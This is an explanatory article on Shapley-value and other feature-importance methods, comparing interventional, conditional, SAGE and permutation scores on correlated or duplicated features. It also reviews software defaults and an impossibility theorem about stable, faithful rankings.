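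Shapley values explain one prediction at a time. To rank features for the whole model, analysts often average the absolute scores over rows. In the four-row example, every value is exactly 1 away from its feature's mean, so the average equals the absolute coefficient, |b|. For other standardised features, the average also depends on how the values are distributed. It is about 0.80|b| for a normally distributed feature but only 0.20|b| for a 0/1 column in which 1% of the values are ones. Different features can therefore rank differently by average score than by standardised coefficient. Copies have the same values in every row, so the ratio of their scores equals the ratio of their coefficients.

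When m copies of z share a weight of 3 equally, each gets an interventional Shapley score of 3/m, so the scores still add up to 3. Permutation importance squares each copy's share of the weight, so the total of its scores changes with m.

### Conditional scores are equal for copies

The conditional value function, also called observational, averages the model's predictions only over rows that match the known features. If x1 is +1, those are rows 1 and 2, where both fits predict 5 and 1, so v({x1}) is 3. If x2 is +1, the matching rows are the same, and v({x2}) is also 3. For row 1, the two value functions give:

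| Known features | Interventional, (3, 0, 2) | Interventional, (1.5, 1.5, 2) | Conditional, both fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x1 | 3 | 1.5 | 3 |
| x2 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |
| w | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| x1 and x2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| x1 and w | 5 | 3.5 | 5 |
| x2 and w | 2 | 3.5 | 5 |
| All three | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Conditional Shapley values give copies equal scores in any model, linear or not. Knowing x1 provides the same information as knowing x2, so the two features make the same contribution to every set that contains neither, and the Shapley formula weights those contributions equally. Conditional Shapley values also use only predictions for rows that can occur, so two models that agree on all such rows get the same scores, even if they divide the weight between the copies differently.

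With penalties of 0.1, the lasso and ridge fits differ slightly in their conditional scores, but only because they give z and w different total weights:

| Fit | Interventional scores of x1, x2, w | Conditional scores of x1, x2, w |
|---|---|---|
| Lasso, all weight on x1 | 2.9, 0, 1.9 | 1.45, 1.45, 1.9 |
| Lasso, equal split | 1.45, 1.45, 1.9 | 1.45, 1.45, 1.9 |
| Ridge | 1.429, 1.429, 1.818 | 1.429, 1.429, 1.818 |

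According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), the coefficient formula gives the conditional scores of a linear model only if the features are independent. The two versions still agree in the last two rows of the table, where the copies are completely dependent, because the model already divides the weight equally between them.

For near-copies, the conditional scores are close to equal. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, considers a linear model of two standardised features with correlation ρ and gives the score of the first as

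φ₁ = b1·x1 + (ρ/2)(b2·x1 − b1·x2)

The score of x2 has the same form with the subscripts swapped. The formula assumes that the expected value of each feature given the other is ρ times the other, as it is for normally distributed features. If the model is 3·x1 and ignores x2, the scores for a row in which both features equal 1 are:

| Correlation ρ | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 0.75 |
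| 0.9 | 1.65 | 1.35 |
| 0.99 | 1.515 | 1.485 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The unused feature's score rises in proportion to the correlation, with no jump when the features become exact copies. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found the same sharing of credit in a simulation with the model x1 + 2·x2 + 3·x3. When only x2 and x3 are correlated, with correlation ρ, and all three features equal 1, Rozenfeld's formula gives x2 a score of 2 + ρ/2 and x3 a score of 3 − ρ/2, so both scores are 2.5 when ρ = 1. Chen and colleagues also found that estimates from sampled feature orders converged more slowly at higher correlations.

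### Deleting a copy can reverse the ranking

Conditional scores depend on how many copies the analyst includes, but not on how the model splits the weight. Kumar and colleagues work this out for a model with features A and B and an exact copy of B, called C. Here, Δ(B, ∅) is the rise in v when B is the first feature known, and Δ(B, A) is the rise when A is already known.

Once C is known, B adds nothing. B comes first in 1/3 of the orders and between A and C in 1/6 of them. In the remaining half, it comes after C. The scores of the copies are therefore

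φ(B) = φ(C) = (1/3)Δ(B, ∅) + (1/6)Δ(B, A)

A comes first in 1/3 of the orders. In the other 2/3, at least one copy precedes it, and a second copy makes no further difference, so

φ(A) = (1/3)Δ(A, ∅) + (2/3)Δ(A, B)

Now remove C and rewrite the model so that B does the work of both. The predictions stay the same, but only two orders remain, and the scores become

φ′(A) = (1/2)Δ(A, ∅) + (1/2)Δ(A, B)

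φ′(B) = (1/2)Δ(B, ∅) + (1/2)Δ(B, A)

In row 1 of the four-row example, A is w, and B and C are the copies x1 and x2. Learning z adds 3 whether or not w is known, so each copy scores 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. After one copy is deleted, the other scores 1.5 + 1.5 = 3. The feature w scores 2 in both cases, so it drops from first place to last, although every prediction is unchanged.

Kumar and colleagues also say that the new score of B differs from the old total for B and C. That does not happen here, since 1.5 + 1.5 = 3. Subtracting the formulas shows when it does:

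φ(B) + φ(C) − φ′(B) = (1/6)[Δ(B, ∅) − Δ(B, A)]

The total changes only if B's contribution depends on whether A is known. Suppose the model is a function of A plus a function of B, and the two features are independent. Then knowing A provides no information about B and doesn't change B's effect, so the bracket is zero. The bracket can be nonzero only if the features are dependent or they interact in the model.

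Suppose z and w have a correlation of 0.5, the model is still 3z + 2w, and both features equal 1 in a given row. Learning z first also raises the expected value of w from 0 to 0.5, so z adds 3 + 1 = 4. If w is known first, the expected value of z is already 0.5, so learning z adds only 3 × 0.5 = 1.5.

For an example of interaction, keep z and w independent and let the model be z·w. In row 1, the first of the two to become known leaves the expected prediction at 0, and the second raises it to 1. The scores are:

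| Model | z, one column | w | Total for z, two copies | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3z + 2w, independent | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3z + 2w, correlation 0.5 | 2.75 | 2.25 | 3.17 | 1.83 |
| z·w, independent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Adding a copy changes the total because z is then more likely to become known before w. With one column, z precedes w in half of the orders. With two copies, at least one precedes w in 2/3 of the orders, and with m copies the share is m/(m + 1). Extra copies raise z's total in the correlated example, where z adds more when it comes first, and lower it in the interaction example, where z adds more when it comes second.

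Kumar and colleagues point out that this could affect a fairness audit. If B is a sensitive characteristic and C is a harmless-looking feature that matches it perfectly, two auditors of the same model would report different scores when only one of them counts C as a separate feature. Someone who knows that C is derived from B could avoid this with asymmetric Shapley values, which average only over feature orders consistent with known causes.

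A change in the list of features also explains an odd result in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020). They find that the conditional scores of two models needn't add up to the scores of their sum. In their example, x and y both equal 5 in one very rare row. In all other rows, x is 1 and y is equally likely to be 1 or 2. For the rare row, y scores 22.5 under the model y² and 0 under the model x, but 13.25 under y² + x. The first two scores treat each model as having only one feature. If both features are included in every model, y scores 11.25 under y² and 2 under x, which add up to 13.25.

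### Why the axioms allow both answers

Analysts often justify Shapley values by a uniqueness theorem. Rozenfeld lists the four axioms behind it:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the total payoff (for a prediction, its difference from the average prediction).
- Symmetry: two players who make the same contribution to every set get the same score.
- Dummy: a player who adds nothing to any set gets zero.
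- Additivity: a player's scores in two games add up to its score in the combined game.

For any given v, the Shapley formula is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms. But the axioms concern v, and the interventional and conditional versions define v differently for the same model.

For the same fit (3, 0, 2), x2 adds nothing to any set in the interventional version, so the dummy axiom gives it zero. The symmetry axiom places no restriction on the copies, because x1 adds 3 and x2 adds 0. In the conditional version, x1 and x2 make the same contribution to every set, so symmetry requires equal scores. The dummy axiom doesn't apply to x2, because x2 adds 3 whenever it comes before x1. The scores in each version satisfy every axiom for that version's value function.

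Sundararajan and Najmi prefer to apply the axioms to the model itself. Their dummy axiom gives zero to any feature that never changes the model's output, which rules out the conditional scores for (3, 0, 2). Their symmetry axiom requires equal scores only if swapping the two features leaves the model unchanged, as it does for (1.5, 1.5, 2) but not for (3, 0, 2). The scores still differ between models that make the same predictions on the data, because a lasso solution can leave either x1 or x2 unused.

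Requiring both zero scores for unused features and equal scores for identical columns doesn't work either. Under (3, 0, 2), both copies would have to score 0 in row 1, and efficiency would then give w the whole 5.

### Credit for features that the model doesn't use

Conditional Shapley scores can be nonzero for features that a linear model doesn't use. Sundararajan and Najmi fitted a lasso to records of 442 diabetes patients to predict disease progression from ten features. The model used body mass index (coefficient 399), blood pressure (4.9) and one blood measurement (291). The other seven features had coefficients of zero but still received nonzero conditional scores. A version that replaces unknown features with fixed baseline values gave all seven a score of zero.

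Sparse data, as well as correlation, could explain those seven scores. Sundararajan and Najmi computed v(S) by averaging predictions over training patients who had the same values for the known features. With continuous measurements, few patients match. If a patient's value for every feature is unique, the first feature known identifies the patient and gets all the credit. Each feature comes first equally often, so all ten get the same score. Sundararajan and Najmi note that adding a tiny amount of noise to the data would produce exactly this result. They also tried counting patients with similar values as matches, but the scores depended on how similar the values had to be.

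The same problem appears in the four rows if we replace x2 with the row number, which the model ignores. The row number identifies the row completely, so in row 1 it gets a conditional score of 2.5, compared with 1.5 for x1 and 1 for w.

Chen and colleagues' experiment is better evidence that correlation produces such credit. They used a US health survey of 25,535 people to predict death within five years. Their linear model contained age, income ratio, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. They estimated conditional scores from the features' means and covariances, assuming a normal distribution, so they didn't need to find people with exactly the same feature values.

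Body mass index had an interventional score of zero but a nonzero conditional score, because it is correlated with features in the model. Including it also made the other features' scores relatively smaller. As with an exact copy, adding a column to the explanation changed the scores while the model stayed the same. Chen and colleagues think this could help detect bias, since a model can depend on a sensitive feature through its correlates even after the feature is removed. They acknowledge that a plain correlation analysis could also find these correlates.

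### What software computes by default

In *shapr*, Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025) review the available packages and find that almost all compute only interventional scores. The name SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) has caused some confusion because Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional value function but approximated them by assuming that features are independent. Jullum, Olsen and colleagues point out that this approximation estimates the interventional version.

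For linear models, the documentation of the Python library SHAP gives a feature's score as its coefficient times its distance from the mean. Users who want the conditional version must select an option called the Impute masker. To calculate conditional scores, Chen and colleagues invert the covariance matrix of the known features, which has no inverse once both copies are known. The scores are still well defined, since knowing both copies is the same as knowing one. SHAP added a warning about such matrices in version 0.52.0, from May 2026, according to its *Release notes* (2026).

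Since version 0.47, released in March 2025, SHAP's default for tree-based models has depended on whether the user supplies a background dataset. It uses the interventional version if they do and a "path-dependent" method if they don't. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) describes recent releases as interventional by default, which is right only when the user supplies a background dataset. Another Python library, shapiq, uses the path-dependent method by default for trees.

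Where a tree splits on an unknown feature, the path-dependent method follows both branches and weights them by the number of training rows that went each way. Jullum and colleagues say that it is meant to estimate conditional scores but is often severely biased. For copies, it can give the same scores as the interventional version. Suppose a tree fits the four rows by splitting on x1 and then on w. Knowing x2 doesn't help the method choose a branch at the x1 split, because the tree contains no information about how x2 relates to x1. The scores in row 1 are therefore 3, 0 and 2, whereas the true conditional scores are 1.5, 1.5 and 2.

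For other kinds of model, analysts can use shapr, an R package by Jullum and colleagues that also has a Python version and is designed mainly for conditional scores. It offers several ways to estimate how the unknown features depend on the known ones. This estimation is the main practical difficulty, because exact scores for d features require a separate conditional distribution for each of the 2^d sets of known features.

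## Why do the scores disagree, and which question does each answer?

The scores disagree because they measure different things, and all of them can be correct. Four choices explain every difference on the four rows: which model the analyst fits, what values replace a missing feature, whether the score measures effects in absolute or squared units, and whether it measures what a feature contributes alone or only what it adds once its copy is known.

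The table gives the scores of x1, x2 and w, in that order. As the penalty approaches zero, the lasso fit approaches (3, 0, 2) when the solver puts all the shared weight on x1, and the ridge fit approaches (1.5, 1.5, 2).

| Score | Lasso fit (3, 0, 2) | Ridge fit (1.5, 1.5, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional Shapley, average size | 3, 0, 2 | 1.5, 1.5, 2 |
| Permutation importance | 18, 0, 8 | 4.5, 4.5, 8 |
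| Conditional Shapley, average size | 1.5, 1.5, 2 | 1.5, 1.5, 2 |
| SAGE | 4.5, 4.5, 4 | 4.5, 4.5, 4 |
| Conditional permutation | 0, 0, 8 | 0, 0, 8 |
| Drop and refit | 0, 0, 4 | 0, 0, 4 |

The top feature is x1 in some cells and w in others. Only SAGE, which the earlier sections didn't cover, ranks both copies above w.

### Dividing up the model's accuracy

SAGE stands for Shapley additive global importance. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, apply the Shapley formula to a model's accuracy instead of to a single prediction. With squared error, the payoff v(S) is

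v(S) = (error of always predicting the average) − (error when only the features in S are known)

They fill in the unknown features as conditional Shapley values do.

In the four rows, always predicting 0 gives a mean squared error of (25 + 1 + 1 + 25)/4 = 13. Knowing either copy reveals z, so the expected prediction is 3z, the error is 2w and the mean squared error is 4. The first copy revealed therefore lowers the mean squared error by 9, and the second doesn't change it. Knowing w always lowers it by 4. Each copy comes before the other in half of the orders, so the scores are 4.5, 4.5 and 4, which add up to 13.

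Covert and colleagues point out that perfectly correlated features always get equal SAGE scores. Their algorithm doesn't guarantee this, because it saves computation by drawing values for the unknown features from the whole dataset. They acknowledge that this shortcut makes the scores reflect the model's mechanism more and the information in each feature less. On the four rows, the algorithm would give 9, 0 and 4 for the fit (3, 0, 2), but still 4.5, 4.5 and 4 for (1.5, 1.5, 2).

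### Changing one thing at a time

Switching from the lasso fit to the ridge fit halves x1's interventional Shapley score and cuts its permutation importance to a quarter. It also raises x2 above zero on both scores. The other four scores in the table stay the same, because drop-and-refit fits its own models and the other three use only predictions for rows where x1 equals x2, on which the two fits agree.

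If the fit stays at (3, 0, 2) and only the values that stand in for unknown features change, the Shapley scores go from 3, 0 and 2 to 1.5, 1.5 and 2, because x2 now gets credit for the information it gives about x1. The same change takes the permutation scores from 18, 0 and 8 to 0, 0 and 8. Both x1 and x2 now score 0 because permutation importance leaves the other copy intact, so z can still be recovered from it.

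Conditional Shapley values and SAGE use the same model, the same stand-in values and the same averaging over orders, but different units. SAGE's units are squared, so each copy gets half of 9, which is more than w's 4. The copies therefore rank above w, as they do in the older score based on explained variance. In general, if z's total coefficient is r times w's and the dataset contains m copies of z, each copy ranks above w by conditional Shapley value when r is greater than m, and by SAGE when r is greater than √m. In the four rows, m = 2 and r = 1.5, which is between √2 (about 1.41) and 2, so the two scores disagree. With a third copy, w would rank first on both.

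Permutation importance also uses squared units, but it ranks the ridge copies below w. It squares each coefficient after ridge regression has split the weight, whereas SAGE splits the squared total. With two copies, both methods happen to give each copy a score of 4.5. With three, each copy would have a permutation score of 2 and a SAGE score of 3.

The remaining choice is which other features are already known when a feature is credited. Alone, x1 and x2 each lower the mean squared error by 9. Once every other feature is known, each lowers it by 0, which is the drop-and-refit score. SAGE averages over all the orders in which the features can be added and gives each 4.5. The feature w scores 4 in every case because its contribution doesn't depend on the other features.

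Covert and colleagues classify importance methods this way and argue that both extremes underestimate some features. Removing one feature at a time makes two copies look unimportant even when they carry a strong signal. Testing each feature alone underestimates features that work together. If the outcome were z·w, for example, z alone would predict nothing and score 0, but removing it from the full model would raise the error from 0 to 1. SAGE would give z and w 0.5 each.

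To check how well each method's scores add up, they also retrained models on several thousand subsets of features and correlated each model's performance with the total score of its features. On a breast cancer dataset, the correlation was −0.04 for drop-and-refit, 0.86 for both SAGE and permutation importance, and 0.87 for testing features alone. On German credit data, it was 0.26 for drop-and-refit and about 0.95 for the other three. This test is fair for scores meant to add up over subsets, but drop-and-refit scores aren't meant to. No score can add up perfectly for identical features, because x1 alone, x2 alone and the pair all reduce the error by 9.

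Copies share credit even in a score that involves no model. *What makes you unique?* (Seiler, Mase and Owen, 2022) uses Shapley values to measure how much each column helps to identify a row. The unit is the bit, and one bit halves the number of matching rows. In the four rows, whichever copy of z comes first provides one bit, the other adds none, and w provides one. The two copies therefore score 0.5 each and w scores 1. Without the duplicate, z would also score 1. The paper's example of near-copies is a person's email address and mobile phone number in a set of transactions.

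### The question behind each score

| Score | Question |
|---|---|
| Interventional Shapley | How much does entering this value, instead of a typical one, change the model's output? |
| Permutation importance | How much worse would this model predict if someone scrambled this column and left the rest alone? |
| Conditional Shapley | How much does learning this value change the output one expects, averaged over what one might already know? |
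| SAGE | How much of the model's accuracy comes from the information in this feature, averaged in the same way? |
| Conditional permutation | How much does this model rely on information that only this feature provides? |
| Drop and refit | How much accuracy would be lost if nobody collected this feature and the analyst fitted a new model? |

Under the fit (3, 0, 2), changing the value of x2 doesn't affect the output, so its interventional score is 0. Someone who knows only x2 can still predict the output fairly well, so its conditional score is 1.5. An organisation that stopped collecting x2 would lose no accuracy after refitting the model, so the drop-and-refit score of x2 is 0.

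### True to the model or true to the data?

Researchers have argued most about the choice between interventional and conditional Shapley values. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) defend the interventional version. Like Sundararajan and Najmi, they object that the conditional version credits a copy that the model doesn't use, and they add a causal argument.

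In their causal argument, Janzing and colleagues distinguish the true attributes of a person or object from the numbers entered into the model. The attributes may affect one another in unknown ways, but only the entered numbers determine the output. To find the effect of one input, one sets it to a value and draws the other inputs from their usual distribution regardless of that value, as the interventional value function does. Janzing and colleagues therefore consider the independence shortcut in SHAP correct in principle, and think it is a mistake to replace it with better conditional estimates.

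Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) had proposed such a replacement earlier that year in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*. They wanted v(S) to be close to the model's prediction when only the features in S are known, and the conditional average is the guess with the smallest mean squared error. Suppose the fit is (3, 0, 2) and we know only that x2 is +1. The conditional average, 3, has a mean squared error of 4, while the interventional value, 0, has an error of 13.

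Aas and colleagues warn that assuming features are independent can give "very wrong explanations", even for a linear model. They compared their method with the original one, which assumes independence, on a model of mortgage default with 28 features in twelve groups. For one customer, the group that raised the predicted risk most under their method lowered it most under the original. Their estimates were also closer to the true scores in simulations, but they defined the true scores as the conditional ones. The simulations therefore show that their method estimates conditional scores well, but can't show that the conditional definition is right.

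Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, argue that two models that behave identically on real data should get the same explanation. Otherwise, a developer can hide a model's dependence on a sensitive feature. If x2 were sensitive, replacing the fit (0, 3, 2) with (3, 0, 2) would lower x2's interventional score from 3 to 0 without changing any prediction on the four rows. The conditional score for x2 would stay at 1.5.

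They demonstrated this with a neural network that predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. They then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same predictions for 98.5% of the data and had similar conditional scores, but its interventional score for sex was zero. Janzing and colleagues could reply that the zero is accurate, because the new network no longer uses the sex column. But an auditor who took the zero as evidence that the predictions had become fairer would be misled.

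Frye and colleagues also tested whether conditional scores measure the information in the data. They trained a random forest to predict whether people had taken LSD from their use of ten other drugs. They then trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of those features and computed Shapley values from the forests' accuracies. These values agreed with the original forest's conditional scores. Such agreement requires a model that predicts about as well as the data allow, because a poor model doesn't reflect all the information in its features.

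In another of their experiments, 20 features were noisy readings of one hidden value, and in 1% of rows the first five readings followed the opposite value. A detector found these outliers with perfect accuracy. A correct explanation should give the first five features the five largest scores. The interventional scores failed this test in about a quarter of cases with very little noise and two thirds with the most noise, because they mix values from different rows, which created new outliers. The conditional scores failed far less often. The test suits conditional scores, though, because the correct answer describes why a row is unusual in the data.

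Rozenfeld (2024) objects that the conditional version treats correlation as causation. In row 1, if x1 caused x2, a causal Shapley value would give x1 the whole 3 and x2 nothing. If x2 caused x1, the scores would be 0 and 3. The conditional scores of 1.5 and 1.5 are the average of these two incompatible results. Rozenfeld regards the impossible rows in the interventional version as a practical problem that analysts can often reduce. The objection to the conditional version is strong against anyone who reads a conditional score as a causal effect, but it has less force if the score only measures information, because each copy reveals the other whichever one is the cause.

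### The loan and gene experiments

In 2020, Chen and colleagues argued that the right version depends on the application. They described interventional scores as "true to the model" and conditional scores as "true to the data", and supported each half of this claim with an experiment.

For the model, they used data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, and fitted a logistic regression to predict default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, then set up to ten of them to the average, one after another. The predicted log odds of default fell much further with the interventional ranking. (They show the difference in a graph and give no figures.)

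This result follows almost directly from the definition, because in a linear model the interventional score b(x − mean) is exactly the amount by which the log odds fall when a feature is set to its mean. For row 1 under the fit (3, 0, 2), the interventional score ranks x1 first, and setting x1 to its mean lowers the log odds by 3, while the conditional score ranks w first, and setting w to its mean lowers them by 2. The experiment shows which inputs move the model's output, but not whether an applicant could change one feature without changing others, or whether doing so would make repayment more likely.

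Chen and colleagues used real gene-expression measurements from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia. They picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random as causal and simulated a drug response by adding noise to the sum of those 40 genes' expression levels. They then fitted a lasso and ranked the genes by average absolute Shapley value. The conditional ranking contained more causal genes than the interventional one at every position in the list, and both did better than a random order.

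An elastic net with interventional scores also recovered more causal genes than the lasso did with interventional scores. Chen and colleagues say that it had "similar efficacy" to the lasso with conditional scores. The elastic net took seconds to tune and fit, while the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop. The four-row table shows why an elastic net can replace conditional scores, since the ridge fit has the same interventional and conditional Shapley scores. Only one of the two, the penalty or the score, needs to share credit between copies.

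Sharing credit doesn't identify the causal gene within a correlated group. If one of two copies is causal, the lasso may give it a coefficient of zero, which puts it at the bottom of the interventional ranking. A ranking that shares credit keeps both on the list, so researchers who plan to test the top genes in a laboratory are less likely to miss the causal one, although they also have to test its copy.

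### Positions in 2025 and 2026

Papers from the past two years still defend different versions. Jullum and colleagues say that interventional scores are known to mislead when features are highly dependent. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version the standard one, which may be true of part of the research literature but not of most software. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* criticises SAGE for crediting features that the model doesn't use but that correlate with important ones. It argues that when there are many such features, the list of important ones becomes unmanageable. In the four rows, this criticism applies to x2's score of 4.5 under the fit (3, 0, 2).

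*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* says that the interventional and conditional versions estimate different quantities, and it favours neither in general. In its example, the model is 2x1 + x3, and the unused x2 has a correlation of 0.8 with x1. The interventional form of SAGE gives x1, x2 and x3 scores of 4, 0 and 1, and the conditional form gives 2.72, 1.28 and 1. The conditional score for x2 is the average of two amounts: the 2.56 units of variance it accounts for when x1 is unknown (0.8² of the 4 that x1 contributes), and the zero it adds once x1 is known. At a correlation of 1, the conditional form would give x1 and x2 scores of 2 each.

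With 500 rows, x2 was significant in all 60 simulated datasets under the conditional form and in 5% of them under the interventional form, which is the expected rate of false alarms. The conditional scores were harder to estimate precisely. Their 95% confidence intervals contained the true score only 77% of the time for x1 and 70% for x2, and the paper reports that larger samples don't solve this problem for strongly correlated features.

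Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, think it is usually a mistake to ask which of two conflicting explanations is correct, because every method makes assumptions. They want authors to report those assumptions, including the value function, along with the scores. They also describe disagreement well beyond the case of identical features, citing a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

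The choice of version may matter less to the people who use the scores. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of Shapley values, including interventional and conditional ones, in 3,735 case reviews by 37 people, some of them professional fraud analysts. Reviewers performed no better with any version than with no explanation, but the explanations consistently made them more confident in their decisions.

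## Can any ranking of correlated features be faithful, stable and complete?

No ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if equally good models put two of the features in opposite orders. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove this in *The Attribution Impossibility* with a four-line argument, which they also checked by computer. The argument applies to any attribution score that orders two features differently across equally good models. Its practical importance depends on how often this happens, which only experiments can show.

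### The theorem and its proof

Suppose a training procedure can return many models, and each model gives every feature a score. A ranking of the features is

- faithful if it never contradicts the model it describes, for example by putting x2 above x1 when x1 has the higher score
- stable if it is the same for every model
- complete if it puts one feature above the other in every pair, with no ties.

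The theorem assumes that one model scores x1 above x2 and another scores x2 above x1. Caraker and colleagues call this the Rashomon property, after the effect Breiman described.

To prove the theorem, let f be a model that scores x1 higher and g a model that scores x2 higher. A complete ranking must put one feature first. If it puts x1 first, stability means it does so for g as well. But g scores x2 higher, so the ranking isn't faithful to g. If the ranking puts x2 first, it isn't faithful to f, for the same reason.

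The paper's formal definition of "faithful" is stricter than the one above. It requires a ranking to put x1 above x2 whenever x1 scores higher, so even a tie is unfaithful. The proof then doesn't need completeness, because a faithful ranking must put x1 first for f and x2 first for g, and no stable ranking can do both. Giving up completeness helps only under the weaker definition. Caraker and colleagues use the weaker definition when they measure unfaithfulness, counting orderings that disagree with a model but not ties.

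### The four rows

With a very light penalty, lasso can return the coefficients (3, 0, 2) or (0, 3, 2) for the four rows, depending on the solver. Coefficient size, permutation importance and interventional Shapley values all rank x1 above x2 for the first fit and the reverse for the second. These two fits satisfy the theorem's assumption, so no complete ranking is faithful to both.

The first fit ranks x1 above w and w above x2, while the second ranks x2 above w and w above x1. A stable ranking that is faithful to both has to tie all three features, not just the copies, even though w is uncorrelated with the copies. Caraker and colleagues say that ties are needed only within a correlated group and that the order between groups can stay faithful. That would be true here if w had a coefficient of 5, because w would rank first however the copies split their total coefficient of 3. It is false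 when a different split moves a copy past a feature outside their group.

Ridge regression has a single solution, close to (1.5, 1.5, 2), so no other solution could produce a different ranking. Ranking w first and tying the copies, x1 and x2, is faithful and stable, but not complete. An analyst could break the tie alphabetically without contradicting the model, but the order would then depend only on the features' names.

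A lasso solver can avoid the theorem in a similar way. Coordinate descent that starts from zero and always updates x1 first gives x1 all the shared weight every time. The ranking x1, w, x2 is faithful, stable and complete for every model the software returns, but swapping the two columns would reverse the order of the copies. Caraker and colleagues accept that the theorem does not apply to training that always returns one model or has a built-in preference among features.

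The paper mistakenly lists zero correlation as a third way to avoid this conflict, because two independent features with equal effects can also swap ranks from one sample to the next. In the paper's own calculation for linear models, if two features have equal true coefficients and correlation ρ, the amount of weight that can move between them for a given small loss of accuracy is proportional to 1/√(1 − ρ). Correlation makes swaps easier, since this amount is ten times as large at a correlation of 0.99 as at 0, but the amount is still positive at 0.

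Conditional Shapley values give exact copies equal scores in every model, so the theorem's assumption fails for the pair. Caraker and colleagues nevertheless argue that the theorem still applies to conditional scores when two features have equal effects and symmetric causal roles. Their proof takes a model in which one feature scores higher and swaps the two features. Such a model exists for near-copies but not for exact copies. At a correlation of 0.99, when both features equal 1, the model 3·x1 gives x1 a conditional score about 2% higher than x2's, and 3·x2 gives the reverse. The theorem applies to these models, though few analysts would care about a reversal that small. The experiments on this point used the SHAP library's interventional mode, which Caraker and colleagues acknowledge doesn't compute true conditional scores.

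### What the computer-checked proof covers

Caraker and colleagues wrote their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The May 2026 version contains 305 theorems and lemmas and 16 axioms, which are statements assumed without proof. The core theorem uses none of the axioms, only the assumption that models disagree. Writing the proofs in Lean also exposed two contradictions in the original axioms. Under one axiom, the features in a group took the lead equally often in any collection of models, which is false if all the models are the same.

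Caraker's repository page for the project lists 357 theorems and six axioms. Much of the reduction in axioms came from turning some into definitions, including the formula for how often a boosted model uses each feature. Lean can confirm what follows from that formula, but not that real software matches it.

The formula concerns gradient boosting, which fits decision trees one after another, each to the errors left by the earlier trees. The feature that gets the first split absorbs much of the signal it shares with its near-copies. Caraker and colleagues assume that in a model with T trees, this feature gets T/(2 − ρ²) splits and each near-copy gets (1 − ρ²) times as many. They also assume that importance is proportional to the number of splits, so the first feature's importance is 1/(1 − ρ²) times that of a near-copy.

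The predicted ratio is rough, as the paper's own measurements show. The table compares it with the ratio of split counts in models built from trees of different depths.

| Correlation | Formula | Depth 1 | Depth 3 | Depth 6 | Depth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.32 | 1.26 | 1.67 | 2.25 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 1.99 | 1.30 | 1.90 | 2.49 |
| 0.95 | 10.26 | 2.16 | 1.32 | 2.03 | 2.62 |

Replacing ρ² with about 0.6ρ² gives a good fit for trees with a single split. At depth 3, the ratio barely depends on the correlation. The paper describes its quantitative bounds as order-of-magnitude predictions, but even this overstates their accuracy at a correlation of 0.95.

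### Is the lasso's ratio infinite?

Caraker and colleagues claim that the ratio is infinite for the lasso at any positive correlation, because the L1 penalty "selects exactly one feature from each correlated group", but the two-feature formulas show that this is wrong. If two features have a correlation of 0.5 with each other and correlations of 0.80 and 0.75 with the outcome, both stay in the model at any penalty λ₁ below 0.7. At λ₁ = 0.1, their coefficients are 0.5 and 0.4, a ratio of 1.25. The ratio is infinite only for penalties from 0.7 up to 0.8, where the first feature drops out too.

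The claim does hold for exact copies if the solver gives one of them all the weight. Other solvers give finite ratios even for copies. FISTA splits the weight equally, and in Kremers's simulation the original column's coefficient was about 16 times its copy's. Caraker and colleagues ran no experiments on the lasso. None of this affects the core theorem, which requires only that two models rank the features in different orders, however small the margin.

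### How often models disagree

The evidence comes mostly from boosted trees. Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets, many from a standard machine-learning benchmark. On each, they trained 20 XGBoost models with different random seeds and ranked each model's features by average absolute Shapley value. They called a dataset unstable if, for at least one pair of features with an absolute correlation above 0.5, more than 10% of the models disagreed with the majority about which ranked higher.

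By this definition, 52 of the 77 datasets (68%) were unstable. The rate was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest. We would expect some increase whatever the cause, because datasets with more features have more pairs, and one unstable pair makes a dataset count as unstable.

The paper calls 68% a conservative lower bound, because testing 20 models often misses a pair that is only just unstable. But the test can also count a stable pair as unstable, and these errors add up across pairs. A pair whose less common order has a true probability of only 5% still has a 7.5% chance of crossing the threshold. A dataset with 30 such pairs would have about a 90% chance of counting as unstable if the pairs were independent. The true rate could therefore be higher or lower than 68%.

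The survey also can't show that correlation causes the instability, because it didn't cover uncorrelated pairs. Caraker and colleagues made that comparison in another experiment in the paper, using features they built from simulated time series. Rankings disagreed on the order of two features from the same series 9.2% of the time on average, and on the order of two features from different groups of series 13.9% of the time.

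Similar importance seems to matter at least as much as correlation. In a dataset of 32,581 loans, three pairs of features had correlations between 0.50 and 0.86, but none was unstable, because one feature in each pair was clearly more important. It is unclear how large the difference has to be. For two features with a correlation of 0.9 and true coefficients that differ by 0.2, the paper reports disagreement 48% of the time in one experiment and none in another. It doesn't explain the discrepancy.

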